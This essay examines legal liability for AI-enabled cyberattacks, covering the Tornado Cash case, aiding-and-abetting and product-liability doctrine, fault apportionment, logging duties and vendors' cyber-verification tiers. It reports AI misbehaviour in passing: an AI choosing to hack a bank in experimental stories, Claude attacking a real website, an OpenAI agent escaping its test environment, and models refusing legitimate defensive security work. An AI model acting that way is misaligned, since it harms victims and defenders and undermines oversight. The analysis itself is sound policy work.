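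Roman Storm co-founded Tornado Cash, open-source software that mixes cryptocurrency from many users so that outsiders can't easily trace a payment. Some of its code runs on a blockchain in a form that nobody can change. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted Storm of conspiring to operate an unlicensed money transmitting business. According to the law firm Willkie (2025), the jury could not agree on the two more serious charges, conspiracy to launder money and conspiracy to violate sanctions.

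The prosecution argued that Storm had run Tornado Cash as a business and not merely published its code. According to *Founder Of Tornado Cash Crypto Mixing Service Convicted Of Knowingly Transmitting Criminal Proceeds* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York), he and his co-founders paid for the service's infrastructure, promoted it and took out more than $12 million in profit. Criminals moved over $1 billion through the service. Storm kept it running after the FBI had publicly linked one large theft to North Korean hackers.

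How much control Roman Storm had over Tornado Cash, the service he co-founded, is disputed. The Block's *DOJ rejects Tornado Cash co-founder Roman Storm's latest bid to dismiss charges* (2026) quotes prosecutors who say that he told victims he had little control, although his team made more than 250 changes to the service's infrastructure. In separate litigation, a federal appeals court ruled in 2024 that the service's unchangeable code was not property that the US Treasury could sanction. Both can be true, because someone may control a website and its supporting software without being able to alter the underlying code.

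The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027* (2026) reports that the judge has set Storm's retrial on the two unresolved charges for 26 April 2027. As of late August 2026, she had not ruled on his request for acquittal. His conviction carries up to five years in prison, and the other two charges carry up to 40.

Crypto Valley Journal's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm fights for acquittal in court* (2026) quotes the DeFi Education Fund, an advocacy group, which warns that if Storm's conviction stands, the government will have "unlimited power to prosecute any software developer" whose code others misuse. The warning is too broad, because the jury convicted Storm on a charge about running a business that moves money, which an author who posts a scanner online doesn't do. But the worry is reasonable for a developer who maintains a service and knows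 that some of its users are criminals.

Someone who publishes an attack framework and then has nothing to do with its users is not much like either man. A company that runs such a framework for paying customers, and keeps serving customers it knows are criminals, would be much more like both.

### Civil liability for helping a wrongdoer

A negligence claim requires only carelessness, but to hold a tool's author responsible for assisting the amateur's wrong, the accountancy firm generally has to prove that the author knowingly helped him. Three recent U.S. Supreme Court decisions make assistance claims difficult. The latest is *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026), in which Justice Sonia Sotomayor's separate opinion also discusses the other two.

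In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), relatives of a man killed in an ISIS attack sued social media companies for hosting the group's posts and recommending them to users. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the companies had not aided and abetted the attack. To aid and abet, a defendant has to participate consciously and culpably in the wrong, so as to help it succeed. The companies had given ISIS no special treatment, and their services had only a distant connection to the attack.

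A scanner's author, who offers everyone the same download, has an even better defence than Twitter did. So does a repository host such as GitHub, if it only stores the file. A model developer that unknowingly serves an attacker on the same terms as any other customer should also avoid liability. But an author who adapted a framework to get the amateur past the accountancy firm's defences would be giving him special help of a kind the social media companies did not give ISIS.

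In *Smith & Wesson v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), Mexico accused American gun manufacturers of aiding illegal sales to drug cartels. The Court accepted that the manufacturers knew of some illegal sales, but rejected the claim because Mexico had not identified particular criminal sales and the manufacturers sold through distributors they did not control. Mexico also pointed to gun designs that appealed to cartel members, but the Court observed that law-abiding customers might like them too.

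Knowing that some criminals use a tool is not enough to make its author liable, and neither is giving it a menacing name or logo. A repository host may know even less than the author, since it often can't tell who downloaded a file or why. A model developer that sells access directly can know much more. If its investigators linked an account to a break-in in progress and the company kept answering that account's requests, a victim could point to a specific crime and customer that the company knew about. The developer of an open-weight model, like the author of a downloadable scanner, usually can't see who is using it or why.

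Sotomayor explains in her opinion why that knowledge matters. Under the common law, a person who gives someone a gun, knowing for certain that the recipient will shoot somebody, can be liable even if they don't want anyone to die. She didn't think Cox, an internet provider that record companies had sued over its customers' piracy, was in that position. Cox knew which connections people had used to copy music, but not which person in a household or university residence had done it.

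The majority in *Cox* went further, holding that a service provider is liable for contributing to a customer's copyright infringement only if it induced the infringement or offered a service tailored to it, so knowledge alone is not enough. The Court threw out the record companies' case, which had once produced a $1 billion verdict, even though Cox had received 163,148 notices of infringement over about two years and, according to the companies, had terminated only 32 subscribers for infringement. Ochoa (2026) notes in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* that the decision seems to reject a broader test that appeals courts had used for more than 50 years.

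If courts applied the same rule to hacking, a scanner's author would not be liable unless they encouraged break-ins, because a scanner has substantial lawful uses. PentAGI probably has such uses too, since companies can use it for authorised tests. A repository host would not be liable unless it promoted a program for crime. Even a model developer that knew a customer was hacking might escape this kind of liability.

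That last result is a good reason not to extend the rule. Sotomayor objects that, under the majority's approach, a provider could connect a customer who says his previous provider cut him off for piracy, without risking liability. Under the same rule, an AI company could accept a hacker who said a rival had just banned him. The AI company would have less excuse than Cox, because it can often read the requests and refuse them one at a time.

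*Cox* interprets copyright law, so no court has to apply it to hacking. The accountancy firm would probably bring an aiding-and-abetting claim under state law, where federal decisions can be persuasive but are not binding. A repository host would also have a defence under section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects online services from many claims over material their users post.

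Storm's lawyers have tried to use *Cox* in a criminal case, telling the judge that the ruling might help him because it concerned a service that customers had misused. Prosecutors replied that Cox had warned and suspended offenders, with a claimed success rate of 98%, whereas Storm had discussed workable measures against crime and decided not to adopt them. The Supreme Court did not require Cox's precautions, but it counted them as evidence that the company had not encouraged piracy. A tool's author can likewise benefit from warning against misuse and refusing to help people who admit to it.

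### When a company builds the tool into a product

Product liability differs in that a defendant may be liable even if everyone meant well. Suppose a company sells an AI agent that checks networks for weaknesses, and the agent uses someone else's scanner. Happe and colleagues note that even an ordinary scanner can be catastrophic when run on a power plant's fragile control systems. If the agent scans a plant and wrecks its equipment, the plant's owner may want to sue the scanner's supplier as well as the agent's.

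The component rule that came up in the *Garcia* case limits such claims. Under section 5 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability, a business that sells or distributes a component is liable only for harm caused by a defect in the component or by a defective integration in which the business took a substantial part.

If a bug made the scanner ignore its list of forbidden machines, the scanner's supplier could be liable for selling a defective component. If the scanner worked as documented but the agent's maker let the model scan control systems without approval, the fault would be in the agent, and the scanner's supplier would be liable only if it had taken a substantial part in designing that arrangement. Giving technical advice about its own scanner would not normally be enough, but helping to choose which commands the model could run unsupervised might be.

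The rule gives the accountancy firm little help, because the amateur assembled the agent himself and the password cracker was not defective. It did what a password cracker should do. Unpaid volunteers who publish free tools would also generally fall outside the rule, since they aren't in the business of selling components.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive explicitly exempts non-commercial open-source software. Its recitals explain that posting a program in an open repository does not by itself place it on the market. The exemption doesn't apply if the supplier charges for the software, or provides it in exchange for personal data that is used for anything other than improving the software's security, compatibility or interoperability.

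A company that builds exempt software into a commercial product is liable for defects in that software, but the volunteer who wrote it is not. If a volunteer's scanner has a bug that erases a customer's family photographs, the customer can claim from the company that sold the agent. This division seems sensible because the company chose the scanner, could test it and earns money from the product.

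Some cases will be less clear, such as when a security company releases an agent framework for free to attract customers to a paid version. Courts would have to decide whether the free release was part of the company's commercial activity.

### Protecting research and placing duties on authors

Security researchers have good reasons to fear broad rules on tools. Defenders need to know how attacks work, and publishing a tool lets organisations test their own security without hiring a specialist. Happe and colleagues give the example of the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control agreement whose member countries added intrusion software to their control list in 2013. Researchers and software companies complained that the controls would obstruct routine work, such as sharing a newly discovered flaw with a colleague abroad or paying a foreigner to report one. The United States declined to implement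 the rule as written, and the countries later narrowed it.

The case for duties is strongest for attack-specific frameworks. A researcher who writes an exploit for one flaw can warn the software's maker and wait for a repair before publishing. Happe and colleagues point out that this is practically impossible with a framework, because nobody knows in advance which flaws it will find. A framework's author also lowers the skill an attacker needs, which is hard to dismiss as a side effect when the framework's main selling point is that it does the work of a skilled tester.

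Happe and colleagues also discuss the philosopher Luciano Floridi's theory, which by default assigns full moral responsibility to everyone who causally contributed to a harm, whatever they intended. The law could hardly use this as a general test for tool authors, because almost every program in an attack contributes something, so developers of web browsers and operating systems would be responsible too.

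Their practical recommendations are more modest. Framework authors should name the exact models they tested and use at least two, so that readers can separate the framework's contribution from the model's. They should build in logging and publish a safety review that explains which actions the framework refuses, which it cannot reliably refuse, and how someone might modify it. A person should supervise the agent whenever it runs outside a closed test network.

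Honest authors could meet these duties fairly easily, and the logs would help an investigator after an accident. The duties would do much less to stop criminals. As Happe and colleagues acknowledge, a human approval step doesn't stop an attacker, who can approve the attack, and anyone with the source code can remove the safeguards. A duty to check users' identities would hinder criminals more, but an author can't fulfill it while letting anyone download and copy the program.

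A legislator would also have to define an attack-specific framework. The low-skilled attacker who breached 14 companies used Claude and Codex, which are general-purpose tools, so a duty limited to attack-specific frameworks might not have protected those victims. Extending the duty to every tool that lets a model run commands would cover much ordinary programming software. The research exemption in the EU's AI Act is similarly hard to delimit. It covers systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research, but Happe and colleagues warn that an open-source release might count as putting a system into service, so a researcher could lose the exemption by publishing.

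## Dividing fault and damages among several parties

When a court finds several parties liable for the same attack, it must also decide how much each of them pays. Most American states use comparative fault, under which a jury gives each party a percentage of the fault. The American Law Institute responded to the near-universal adoption of this approach with the apportionment volume of its *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts*. The volume tells juries to consider each party's conduct, including whether the party knew of the risk and whether it intended the harm, and how strongly that conduct was connected to the harm.

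Causation is therefore only part of fault. Suppose an attacker uses a public password cracker and a hosted model, and the two tools have equal Shapley values. The cracker's author can't see who uses the program and could prevent misuse only by withdrawing it from everyone. The model's developer had flagged the attacker's account a week earlier and could have suspended it in a minute. A jury could reasonably assign the developer a substantial percentage of the fault and the author none. Who pays is a separate question, because the attacker may bear most of the fault but be impossible to find.

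Jack Nelson, a security chief and lawyer at the software company Ivanti, told Tucker that accountability for the 2026 break-ins will depend on what the companies knew, what they understood could happen and what guardrails they had. With some hesitation, he compared a developer to a tiger's owner who leaves the cage unlocked. The comparison shows how someone can be at fault without intending harm. It is slightly inaccurate as law, because a tiger's owner generally has to pay for the harm it does even if the cage was locked.

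### When safeguards reduce a maker's blame

Happe and colleagues start from the position that a person who delegates a task to an agent remains responsible for its foreseeable actions. The user can't pass all the responsibility to the makers of the model or the tool unless the makers built it for malicious purposes or hid instructions in it. But a maker can share the blame if it failed to take due care.

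A maker is culpable only if they could have foreseen the harm and had enough power to prevent it. Happe and colleagues would therefore excuse a framework author whose safeguards fail against a later model in a way nobody could have foreseen. The author's work is still one of the causes of the harm.

The safeguard also has to address the kind of harm that occurred. A maker that relied on human approval deserves some credit if an agent strays despite it, but very little if a criminal approved every step.

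This reasoning protects the author of a downloadable tool better than the developer of a hosted model, because the developer can keep updating its safeguards. Having had adequate safeguards at launch may therefore be a weak defense for the developer six months later.

### How people judge the user, the AI and the developer

Jurors may not reason like ethicists. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five online experiments, one with 50 British and American participants and the others with about 160 each. Participants read that a widely used AI system had hacked hundreds of accounts at a fictional bank after dealing with a user. They rated each party from 0 to 100 on how much it had caused the losses, how much blame it deserved and how well it could foresee the outcome. They also judged how likely the losses would have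 been without that party.

In the first study, Brown asked the AI only to "generate money quickly", and the AI chose to hack the bank. Participants gave the AI 80 for causation and 78 for blame, compared with 42 and 45 for Brown.

The table shows the main results of three later studies, with causation before the slash and blame after it.

| Parties in the story | Who chose to hack | User | AI | Developer |
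|---|---|---|---|---|
| User and AI | User | 82 / 87 | 62 / 47 | Not mentioned |
| User and AI | AI | 51 / 50 | 80 / 74 | Not mentioned |
| User, AI and developer | User | 86 / 88 | 54 / 49 | 78 / 78 |
| User, AI and developer | AI | 38 / 36 | 73 / 68 | 82 / 82 |
| User, model and tool | User | 89 / 93 | Model 52 / 48, tool 57 / 50 | Not mentioned |
| User, model and tool | AI | 25 / 28 | Model 69 / 70, tool 78 / 79 | Not mentioned |

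Participants mostly blamed whichever party chose the crime. Autonomy beyond that made little difference. The AI's scores hardly changed in a further version where it also picked its own goal.

People blamed a human more than an AI for the same choice. When Brown asked an AI to make money and it decided to hack the bank, the AI's blame score was 74. When Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, Brown's score was 94.

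Participants blamed the developer heavily even though it was only indirectly involved in the hack. In one version, its tests had shown that the AI could suggest attacks on banks, but it released the system anyway to beat its competitors. In the other, it had not tested the system properly. Participants rated the developer that ignored its tests as better able to foresee the harm (81 versus 62), but they blamed the two about equally. They therefore showed no obvious leniency toward the developer that failed to test properly, although the two versions also differed in who chose to hack.

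Carro and Lagnado conclude that mentioning a developer makes people judge the user less harshly. When the AI chose to hack, the user, Brown, had a causation score of 51 in the version without a developer and 38 in the version with one. But the version without a developer also said that Brown wanted the money for a political campaign. The version with a developer left this out and added that he had gone shopping while the AI worked unsupervised. In the first study, which mentioned neither the campaign nor the shopping, he scored 42, so mentioning the developer may have had little effect.

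The effect of splitting the AI into a model and a tool is more convincing. When the AI chose to hack, the split lowered the user's causation score to 25, well below both 42 and 51. Participants rated each party on a separate scale, so they could raise one score without lowering another. They also rated the tool somewhat higher than the model. However, this "agentic tool" retrieved passwords and transferred money autonomously, so it was more like a harness with its tools than a public scanner, and the result doesn't suggest that jurors would blame a scanner's author.

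### What the experiments suggest about juries

How a lawyer describes an AI system might affect the division of fault. If we convert the blame scores into shares, the user gets 36% of the blame in the first study and 16% when the story splits the AI in two. A user's lawyer would then benefit from listing the parts separately. Splitting a part can change the Shapley values in a similar way.

The participants never divided blame into percentages, though, and a court can't order an AI to pay. A jury would have to decide whether the blame people place on the AI should go to its developer, its user or nobody. The experiments did not test that decision, which could affect damages more than anything they measured.

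The stories also did not include a tool's author, a victim with poor security or a developer that had taken every reasonable precaution. Participants read a short account in which the facts were settled, whereas jurors hear both sides, receive instructions from a judge and argue with each other. The results are also less relevant to Britain, where juries rarely decide negligence claims.

In *Towards a computational model of responsibility judgments in sequential human-AI collaboration*, Tsirtsis, Gomez-Rodriguez and Gerstenberg found another difference in how people judge humans and AI. Fifty participants watched simulated car journeys in which a human and an AI shared the driving and arrived too late. Participants held the human more responsible if a different decision would have got the car there on time. Their judgements of the AI depended mostly on how much it had actually contributed.

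If jurors think about hacking in the same way, they may not be very receptive to a developer's argument that the attacker would otherwise have used another model. This is only a possibility, because a late arrival at work is very different from a break-in. In *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*, Monroy draws on his work as a trial consultant to warn developers that jurors may regard an AI's unexpected behaviour as foreseeable and treat it as evidence of inadequate safeguards.

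### Dividing a loss of $10 million

Here is an invented example. An attacker takes over a delivery company's AI agent and uses it, along with some public tools, to break into a manufacturer. The manufacturer loses $10 million. A jury divides the fault as follows:

- 60% to the attacker, whom nobody can trace.
- 20% to the model developer, which ignored alerts about the agent's activity.
- 10% to the delivery company, the deployer, which gave the agent permissions it didn't need.
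- 10% to the manufacturer, which had not repaired a known flaw.

The tools' developers have no share because they did nothing careless, even if the attack would have failed without their software. How much the manufacturer recovers depends on who has to cover the attacker's $6 million.

| Rule | Developer pays | Deployer pays | Manufacturer recovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several liability | $2 million | $1 million | $3 million |
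| Joint and several liability | Up to $9 million | Up to $9 million | $9 million in total |
| Reallocation in proportion | $5 million | $2.5 million | $7.5 million |

Under several liability, each defendant pays only its own share, so the manufacturer is left to cover the attacker's $6 million. Under joint and several liability, the manufacturer can collect everything except its own 10% from either defendant. Under reallocation, the court divides the attacker's share among the other three parties in proportion to their fault, which adds $3 million to the developer's share and $1.5 million each to the deployer's and the manufacturer's.

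If a state doesn't let juries assign fault to an unidentified person, the result is also $7.5 million, as long as the jury keeps the other three parties' shares of fault in the same proportions. A few states still follow an older rule that generally bars a careless victim from recovering anything in negligence, so the manufacturer would get nothing there.

States disagree so much that the Restatement sets out five alternative systems instead of choosing one. California applies joint and several liability to economic losses, such as lost income, but several liability to noneconomic losses, such as pain and suffering. A hacked company's losses are mostly economic, so California's rule would be relatively favorable to it.

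In this example, several liability leaves the manufacturer bearing 70% of the loss with only 10% of the fault, while joint and several liability can leave the developer paying 90% with 20% of the fault. Reallocation avoids both extremes, which seems fairer when the attacker cannot be made to pay and everyone else was somewhat careless. The choice of rule changes the manufacturer's recovery by up to $6 million. Under several liability, persuading the jury to shift five percentage points of fault from the attacker to the developer would add only $500,000.

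### Failing to guard against an intentional wrong

Under Section 14 of the Restatement on apportionment, a party at fault for failing to protect someone from the specific risk of an intentional wrong is jointly and severally liable for the wrongdoer's share as well as its own.

The rule exists because juries usually assign most of the fault to the criminal. Without it, a motel owner who should have kept out violent intruders might pay very little when one got in. If the rule covered both defendants in the example, the developer could owe up to $8 million and the deployer up to $7 million, even in a state that otherwise uses several liability. The manufacturer could still collect no more than $9 million in total.

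The developer would probably argue that it had no duty to protect the manufacturer from hackers. If it did have that duty, ignoring alerts about an attack looks like a failure to guard against a specific risk. The rule fits the deployer less well if its excessive permissions mainly created a risk of accidents. The rule wouldn't affect a tool's author who had no duty to protect the victim.

Not every state accepts the rule. A murder victim's estate asked the Indiana Supreme Court to adopt it, but the court declined (Indiana Courts, 2013). The jury had assigned 97% of the fault to the killer and 2% to the motel's owner, so the owner owed only that 2%.

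In a 2003 Washington Supreme Court case, a careless defendant argued that she should not have to pay for the part of the loss caused by other people's intentional wrongs. The court agreed that the trial judge had to separate that part from the rest. This is difficult after a break-in, because the carelessness and the crime may have caused the same loss.

### The EU rule on joint liability

Under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, courts can hold two or more businesses jointly and severally liable if each is liable for the same damage. If an attack destroyed someone's family photographs, that person could therefore claim the full loss from either the developer of a defective model or the company that built it into a defective agent. The claimant's own carelessness could reduce the claim.

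National law governs how the businesses then divide the cost, but the Directive adds some protection for small software makers. If a company builds a small firm's program into its own product and agrees in advance not to seek repayment from that firm, the Directive makes the agreement binding.

As a company, the manufacturer in the example could use none of this.

### Who bears the cost in the end

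A defendant that pays more than its share can bring a contribution claim against the others. If the developer pays the manufacturer $9 million, the developer can claim $1 million from the deployer and $6 million from the attacker. It will probably collect only from the deployer and end up paying $8 million.

A settlement can change how much the manufacturer recovers. Suppose the deployer settles early for $400,000. Under the Restatement's approach, the manufacturer's claim against the developer falls by the deployer's full $1 million share, so the manufacturer recovers $8.4 million in total instead of $9 million. Some states subtract only the settlement amount, so the manufacturer still recovers $9 million.

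Contracts can shift the cost again through indemnities, which are promises to cover someone else's loss. Software companies often require business customers to indemnify them against claims that arise from the customer's use. If the deployer agreed to such a clause, the developer might recover all $9 million from the deployer. But courts often read these clauses narrowly and may refuse to make a customer pay for the developer's own carelessness unless the wording is clear.

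Neither an indemnity nor the disclaimer in a typical open-source licence reduces what the victim can claim, because the victim never agreed to either. An indemnity is worth only what the party that gave it can pay. When he opened his account, the amateur who broke into the accountancy firm may have promised to cover the developer's losses, but that promise is worth almost nothing.

Insurance may cover part of the bill. In an interview for *When AI quietly breaks things, who pays?* (Zorz, 2026), David Halbreich, a lawyer who helps companies claim on their policies, said AI companies usually need cover for wrongful acts by their leaders and for mistakes in their professional services. These policies normally cover claims made while they are in force, whenever the mistake happened, but some exclude conduct before a set date. If the attack happened in 2026 and the manufacturer sued in 2028, the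 developer would have to claim on its 2028 policy.

A merger can leave a gap in insurance coverage. The old policy may exclude any claim that involves conduct after the merger, while the new one excludes conduct before it. If the developer had released the model before a merger and ignored the alerts afterwards, each insurer might say that the other should pay.

Halbreich also warns that an insurer can use a company's answers on its insurance application to deny a claim. Insurers now ask AI companies for records such as their procedures for human oversight. If the developer had stated that its staff reviewed every serious alert, the evidence that it ignored some could establish its fault and also lead the insurer to deny its claim.

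The victim may also be insured. InternetUA's *Компанії сперечаються, хто має платити за збитки від AI-атак* (2026) reports that cyber insurers may cover an AI attack's response costs, data recovery and lost business, then seek repayment from negligent third parties. An insurer that does this generally has no stronger claim than its customer had. If the manufacturer's insurer paid the whole $10 million, it could recover at most $3 million under several liability. Many cyber policies also exclude some attacks by states, so whether the insurer pays can depend on who carried out the attack.

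InternetUA also describes a disagreement among executives at a Reuters conference in New York. The head of Kraft Heinz wanted AI developers to take more responsibility, but didn't say who should compensate victims. The head of UPS stressed that companies must protect the data they collect. A Google representative compared AI developers to computer makers, whose customers may also use the products to commit crimes. That comparison works better for an open-weight model than for one that runs on the developer's own servers.

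### When records of tool calls are missing

All these calculations assume that the victim can prove what each party did. Suppose instead that the delivery company kept no record of its agent's tool calls. The harness could use models from two developers, and the attacker could also type commands by hand. Experts estimate a 45% chance that the first developer's model wrote the command that broke in, a 35% chance that the second's did and a 20% chance that the attacker typed it. There is an 80% chance that one of the models wrote it, but the manufacturer can't show that either developer's model probably did. If its claim against each developer depends on proving that the developer's model wrote the command, both claims fail.

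Srinivasan, writing on the Berkeley Technology Law Journal's website, describes a similar problem that arises when one company's agent hands a task to a second company's agent, which calls a third. Nobody chose that combination in advance, and a deployer may not know which agents worked on its behalf. Without a record of each handoff, a victim has almost no way to show which agent caused the harm, and a court has no evidence for dividing the fault.

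The party with the best records may also be the defendant. The California Attorney General says that hundreds of agents took part in the Hugging Face attack over about two and a half days. He alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen communications. If an attorney general with subpoena power has this much trouble getting records, a private victim would probably have more, at least before suing and gaining the right to demand documents.

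### Disclosure, presumptions and burden-shifting

A disclosure duty makes a party hand over the records it has. This is the best remedy when good logs exist, because they help the court find out what happened and can clear or implicate a defendant. It doesn't help when nobody kept logs. American courts can punish a party for destroying evidence once it expects a lawsuit, but that doesn't require a deployer to record tool calls beforehand. Srinivasan therefore proposes mandatory records of every handoff between agents, including the instructions, the output and the developer of each agent.

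The EU Directive creates a presumption against defendants that withhold evidence, and a legislature could also extend it to companies that failed to keep required logs. In the example, the court would presume that the delivery company's permissions had made the attack possible unless the company proved otherwise. This would give the company a strong reason to keep records. The presumption should apply only to parties that could have kept the missing record, which excludes the author of a downloaded scanner.

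Srinivasan suggests another possible presumption, that the developer of the agent coordinating the others bears primary responsibility. This makes sense for a commercial system, because that developer is well placed to record the handoffs between agents. It would accomplish little against criminals, who may supply the coordinating software themselves, as the attackers did in the 2025 spying campaign, or get it from a volunteer who gives it away.

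Burden-shifting goes further and makes each defendant prove that he did not cause the harm. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired towards a companion, and a pellet hit him in the eye. He could not tell who had fired it, so the California Supreme Court held both hunters liable unless one could prove that the pellet was not his. The manufacturer would struggle to use this rule because both hunters had been careless and one of them had certainly fired the pellet, whereas the second developer may have taken every precaution and the attacker may have typed the command himself.

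Shifting the burden in such a case could make a careful developer pay just because someone else kept no log. A presumption against the company that should have kept the log is fairer. A legislature would still have to decide how long companies must keep these logs, because lawsuits can begin years after an attack and the logs may be full of customers' private data.

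## Setting rules for an agent's access to tools

The technician who asked an agent to list the machines on her office network now wants it to do this every week on its own. Her company, as the deployer, has to decide what the agent may do. It can set rules about which tools the agent calls, how it uses them, which machines it reaches, who may use the agent, or what combined effect its actions may have over a session. The model's developer can set the same kinds of rules, though it sees less of the network.

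A criminal who builds his own harness leaves out the deployer's rules. Those rules therefore protect mainly against accidents and outsiders who take over an honest company's agent. A criminal who uses a hosted model can't delete the developer's rules, although he can switch to another model.

### The tool

An allowlist names the tools an agent may call, and the harness blocks calls to any others. The allowlist for the technician's agent would contain only the scanner and the catalogue of known flaws. If someone planted instructions in the catalogue telling the agent to crack passwords, the agent could not call a password cracker.

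A list of permitted tools limits an agent only if each tool is narrow. A command line can run any program on the machine, so a deployer who adds one to the list in effect permits every program installed there, plus any substitutes the agent can write for missing programs.

A person's choice of tool also reveals little about whether they are a criminal. Guru and colleagues found that 80% of the banned accounts they studied used Claude Code, an ordinary programming product, and that how people accessed the model was unrelated to how risky they were. Banning attack tools outright would mostly hurt security teams.

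Registries and code hosts leave most of the choice of tools to the deployer. When the official MCP Registry opened in preview in 2025, its operators checked that a publisher controlled the account or web domain in a server's name, but left scanning for malicious code to others. A listing was therefore evidence of a server's origin, not its safety. GitHub's rules have explicitly allowed dual-use security tools, including exploits, since 2021. They forbid using GitHub itself to support an unlawful attack, such as by delivering malware from it, and GitHub can restrict a file during widespread abuse. These rules are reasonable for a host that can't see what people do with a download, but they would not have hindered the amateur who ran his password cracker at home.

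### The action

One tool can serve very different purposes. Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, describe four requests about the same private program. The first asks for a list of coding errors, and the second asks for common security flaws. The third also asks for attack code for any flaw found, and the fourth also asks to find targets online and run the code against them. A deployer could allow the first two, require approval for the third and forbid the fourth.

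Linder and colleagues rate a request on five properties: how much of an attack the answer would complete, how much harm the attack could do, how much expertise the work takes, how much the answer would help a defender, and how often honest users ask for it. They ignore the stated purpose because anyone can lie about it. Three leading models refused a request with one introduction and complied when a different introduction preceded a request for the same actions. The ratings are expert opinion, and the experts sometimes disagreed, so the framework makes a policy easier to inspect but not objective.

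They also suggest distinguishing between helping with an action and carrying it out. For example, the technician's agent might draft a firewall change that only a person could apply. If the agent misunderstood the network, the result would be a bad draft instead of an outage.

Anthropic enforces rules on actions one request at a time. According to Guru and colleagues, safeguards on the company's most capable models automatically block prohibited activity, such as developing ransomware or stealing data on a large scale. Anthropic directs people doing riskier dual-use work to its verification programme.

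Refusals burden defenders, who have to discuss attacks to stop them. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,390 requests from student teams defending live systems in a competition. Three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of the requests, counting vague answers as refusals. They refused 43.8% of requests for help strengthening systems against attack and 34.3% of those for analysing malware, but none for reading logs. Current models may behave quite differently.

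In another of their results, which probably matters more today, the models refused 21.8% of requests in which students mentioned that they had permission, compared with 11.6% of the others. Removing the mention lowered the rate to 13.7% on the same tasks, though some of that drop could be due to chance, since a model that refuses a request once may answer it the next time. An attacker can make the same claim, so a developer is right not to trust it, but treating it as a sign of guilt punishes honest users. To treat defenders differently from attackers, the developer needs evidence that is harder to fake.

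### The target

Technicians routinely scan their own networks, but running the same scan on a stranger's network may be a crime. A rule about which systems an agent may target reflects this difference better than a rule about which tools it may use. KIberblick's *Claudes Cyber-Schutz bremst Security-Arbeit* (2026) quotes Anthropic's usage policy, in force since 12 November, as permitting security research on systems that the user owns or operates. OpenAI also allows work on systems that the user has explicit permission to test.

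The rule needs to be enforced outside the model, as Claude's attacks on a real website during Anthropic's misconfigured tests showed. A firewall that dropped every connection to an unlisted address should have stopped those attacks, regardless of the model's reasoning. Even such barriers can have flaws, as OpenAI learned when its agent escaped a test environment and reached Hugging Face.

A model developer has more trouble enforcing this rule, because it can see the address in a command but not who owns the machine. It could ask customers to prove they control the target by placing a code on it, much as website owners do to get a security certificate. This would suit a company testing its own site, but it would be awkward for an outside researcher who has permission to test the site but can't edit it, or for an investigator examining the attacker's server.

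A target rule also doesn't prevent harm to machines on the list, such as an agent deleting its own company's files. But for staff who test only their employer's network, the rule adds little burden beyond keeping the list up to date.

### The user's verified identity

Anthropic and OpenAI both relax some safeguards for people whose identity and work they have checked. In April 2026, Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasted OpenAI's plan for wide, verified access with Anthropic's release of Mythos Preview to about 40 organisations. Anthropic has since moved towards OpenAI's approach. In August, it announced plans to widen its programme, along with a $35 million fund for securing open-source software (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026). It introduced three tiers in October.

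The table follows Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) and OpenAI's page on Daybreak, the current name for OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber.

| Tier | Who can apply | What approval unlocks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether a flaw is real |
| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Authorised penetration tests, writing exploits and attack tools |
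| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Organisations, for up to 25 users | Authorised tests of critical systems, such as power grids |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Adults, organisations and governments | Fewer refusals of defensive work on some models, generally not the newest |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Organisations | Fewer refusals on newer models, and access to the specialised GPT-5.6 Cyber |

An individual applying to Anthropic shows a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. A penetration-testing firm that wants Red Team Access needs further proof, such as an industry accreditation or a recent credit for finding a published flaw. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every application for Specialized Access.

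Some limits remain after approval. Anthropic prohibits extortion, denial-of-service attacks and mass destruction of data in all tiers. OpenAI keeps reduced refusals off until an administrator enables them. On most newer models, the user must also turn them on for each request. Neither company lets approved customers simply pass the access on to their own clients.

A thief can copy the key or login sent with each request, so both companies also set rules for credentials. Anthropic requires Defense Access organisations to replace their API keys at least every seven days, and will stop accepting long-lived keys from them on 15 December 2026. OpenAI requires individuals to register a physical security key. Under a seven-day limit, the activist who spent a month attacking companies with stolen keys would at least have had to keep finding new ones.

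An identity check can't reveal what someone will do next. One member of the espionage group GTG-10007 had interned at a security company, which would look good on an application. Verification is therefore a reason to refuse fewer of a person's requests, but not to stop monitoring them. Anthropic generally requires participants to let it retain their data so that it can look for misuse.

### Complaints from defenders

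The best-known complaint concerns Hugging Face's experience in July 2026, when models refused much of its forensic work. Fortune (2026) identifies those models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Defense Access now covers malware analysis, and Anthropic aims to answer applications for it within two days. The attack on Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days, so a company would do well to apply before it is attacked. Anthropic aims to complete Red Team reviews within two weeks but acknowledges that they are running late.

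Another complaint came from a developer who asked Claude Code to look for simple flaws in his own project. According to KIberblick, Claude found one he could fix with a single line, and then the safeguards stopped the work. He finished with GLM 5.3, an open-weight model. This is one person's account, and he did not name the Claude model, but his post drew more than 500 points on the forum Hacker News.

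Verified users also complain about refusals. InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект все частіше відмовляється допомогти у питаннях кібербезпеки* (2026) reports that the same request can get a full answer one day and a refusal another. Chris Anley, chief scientist at the security firm NCC Group, said this matters because it is almost impossible to confirm that a flaw is dangerous without trying to reproduce it. Chris Thompson, who runs the firm RemoteThreat, thinks the restrictions push law-abiding specialists towards Chinese open-weight models. Anthropic warns that approved users may still be blocked from permitted work, but does not say how often.

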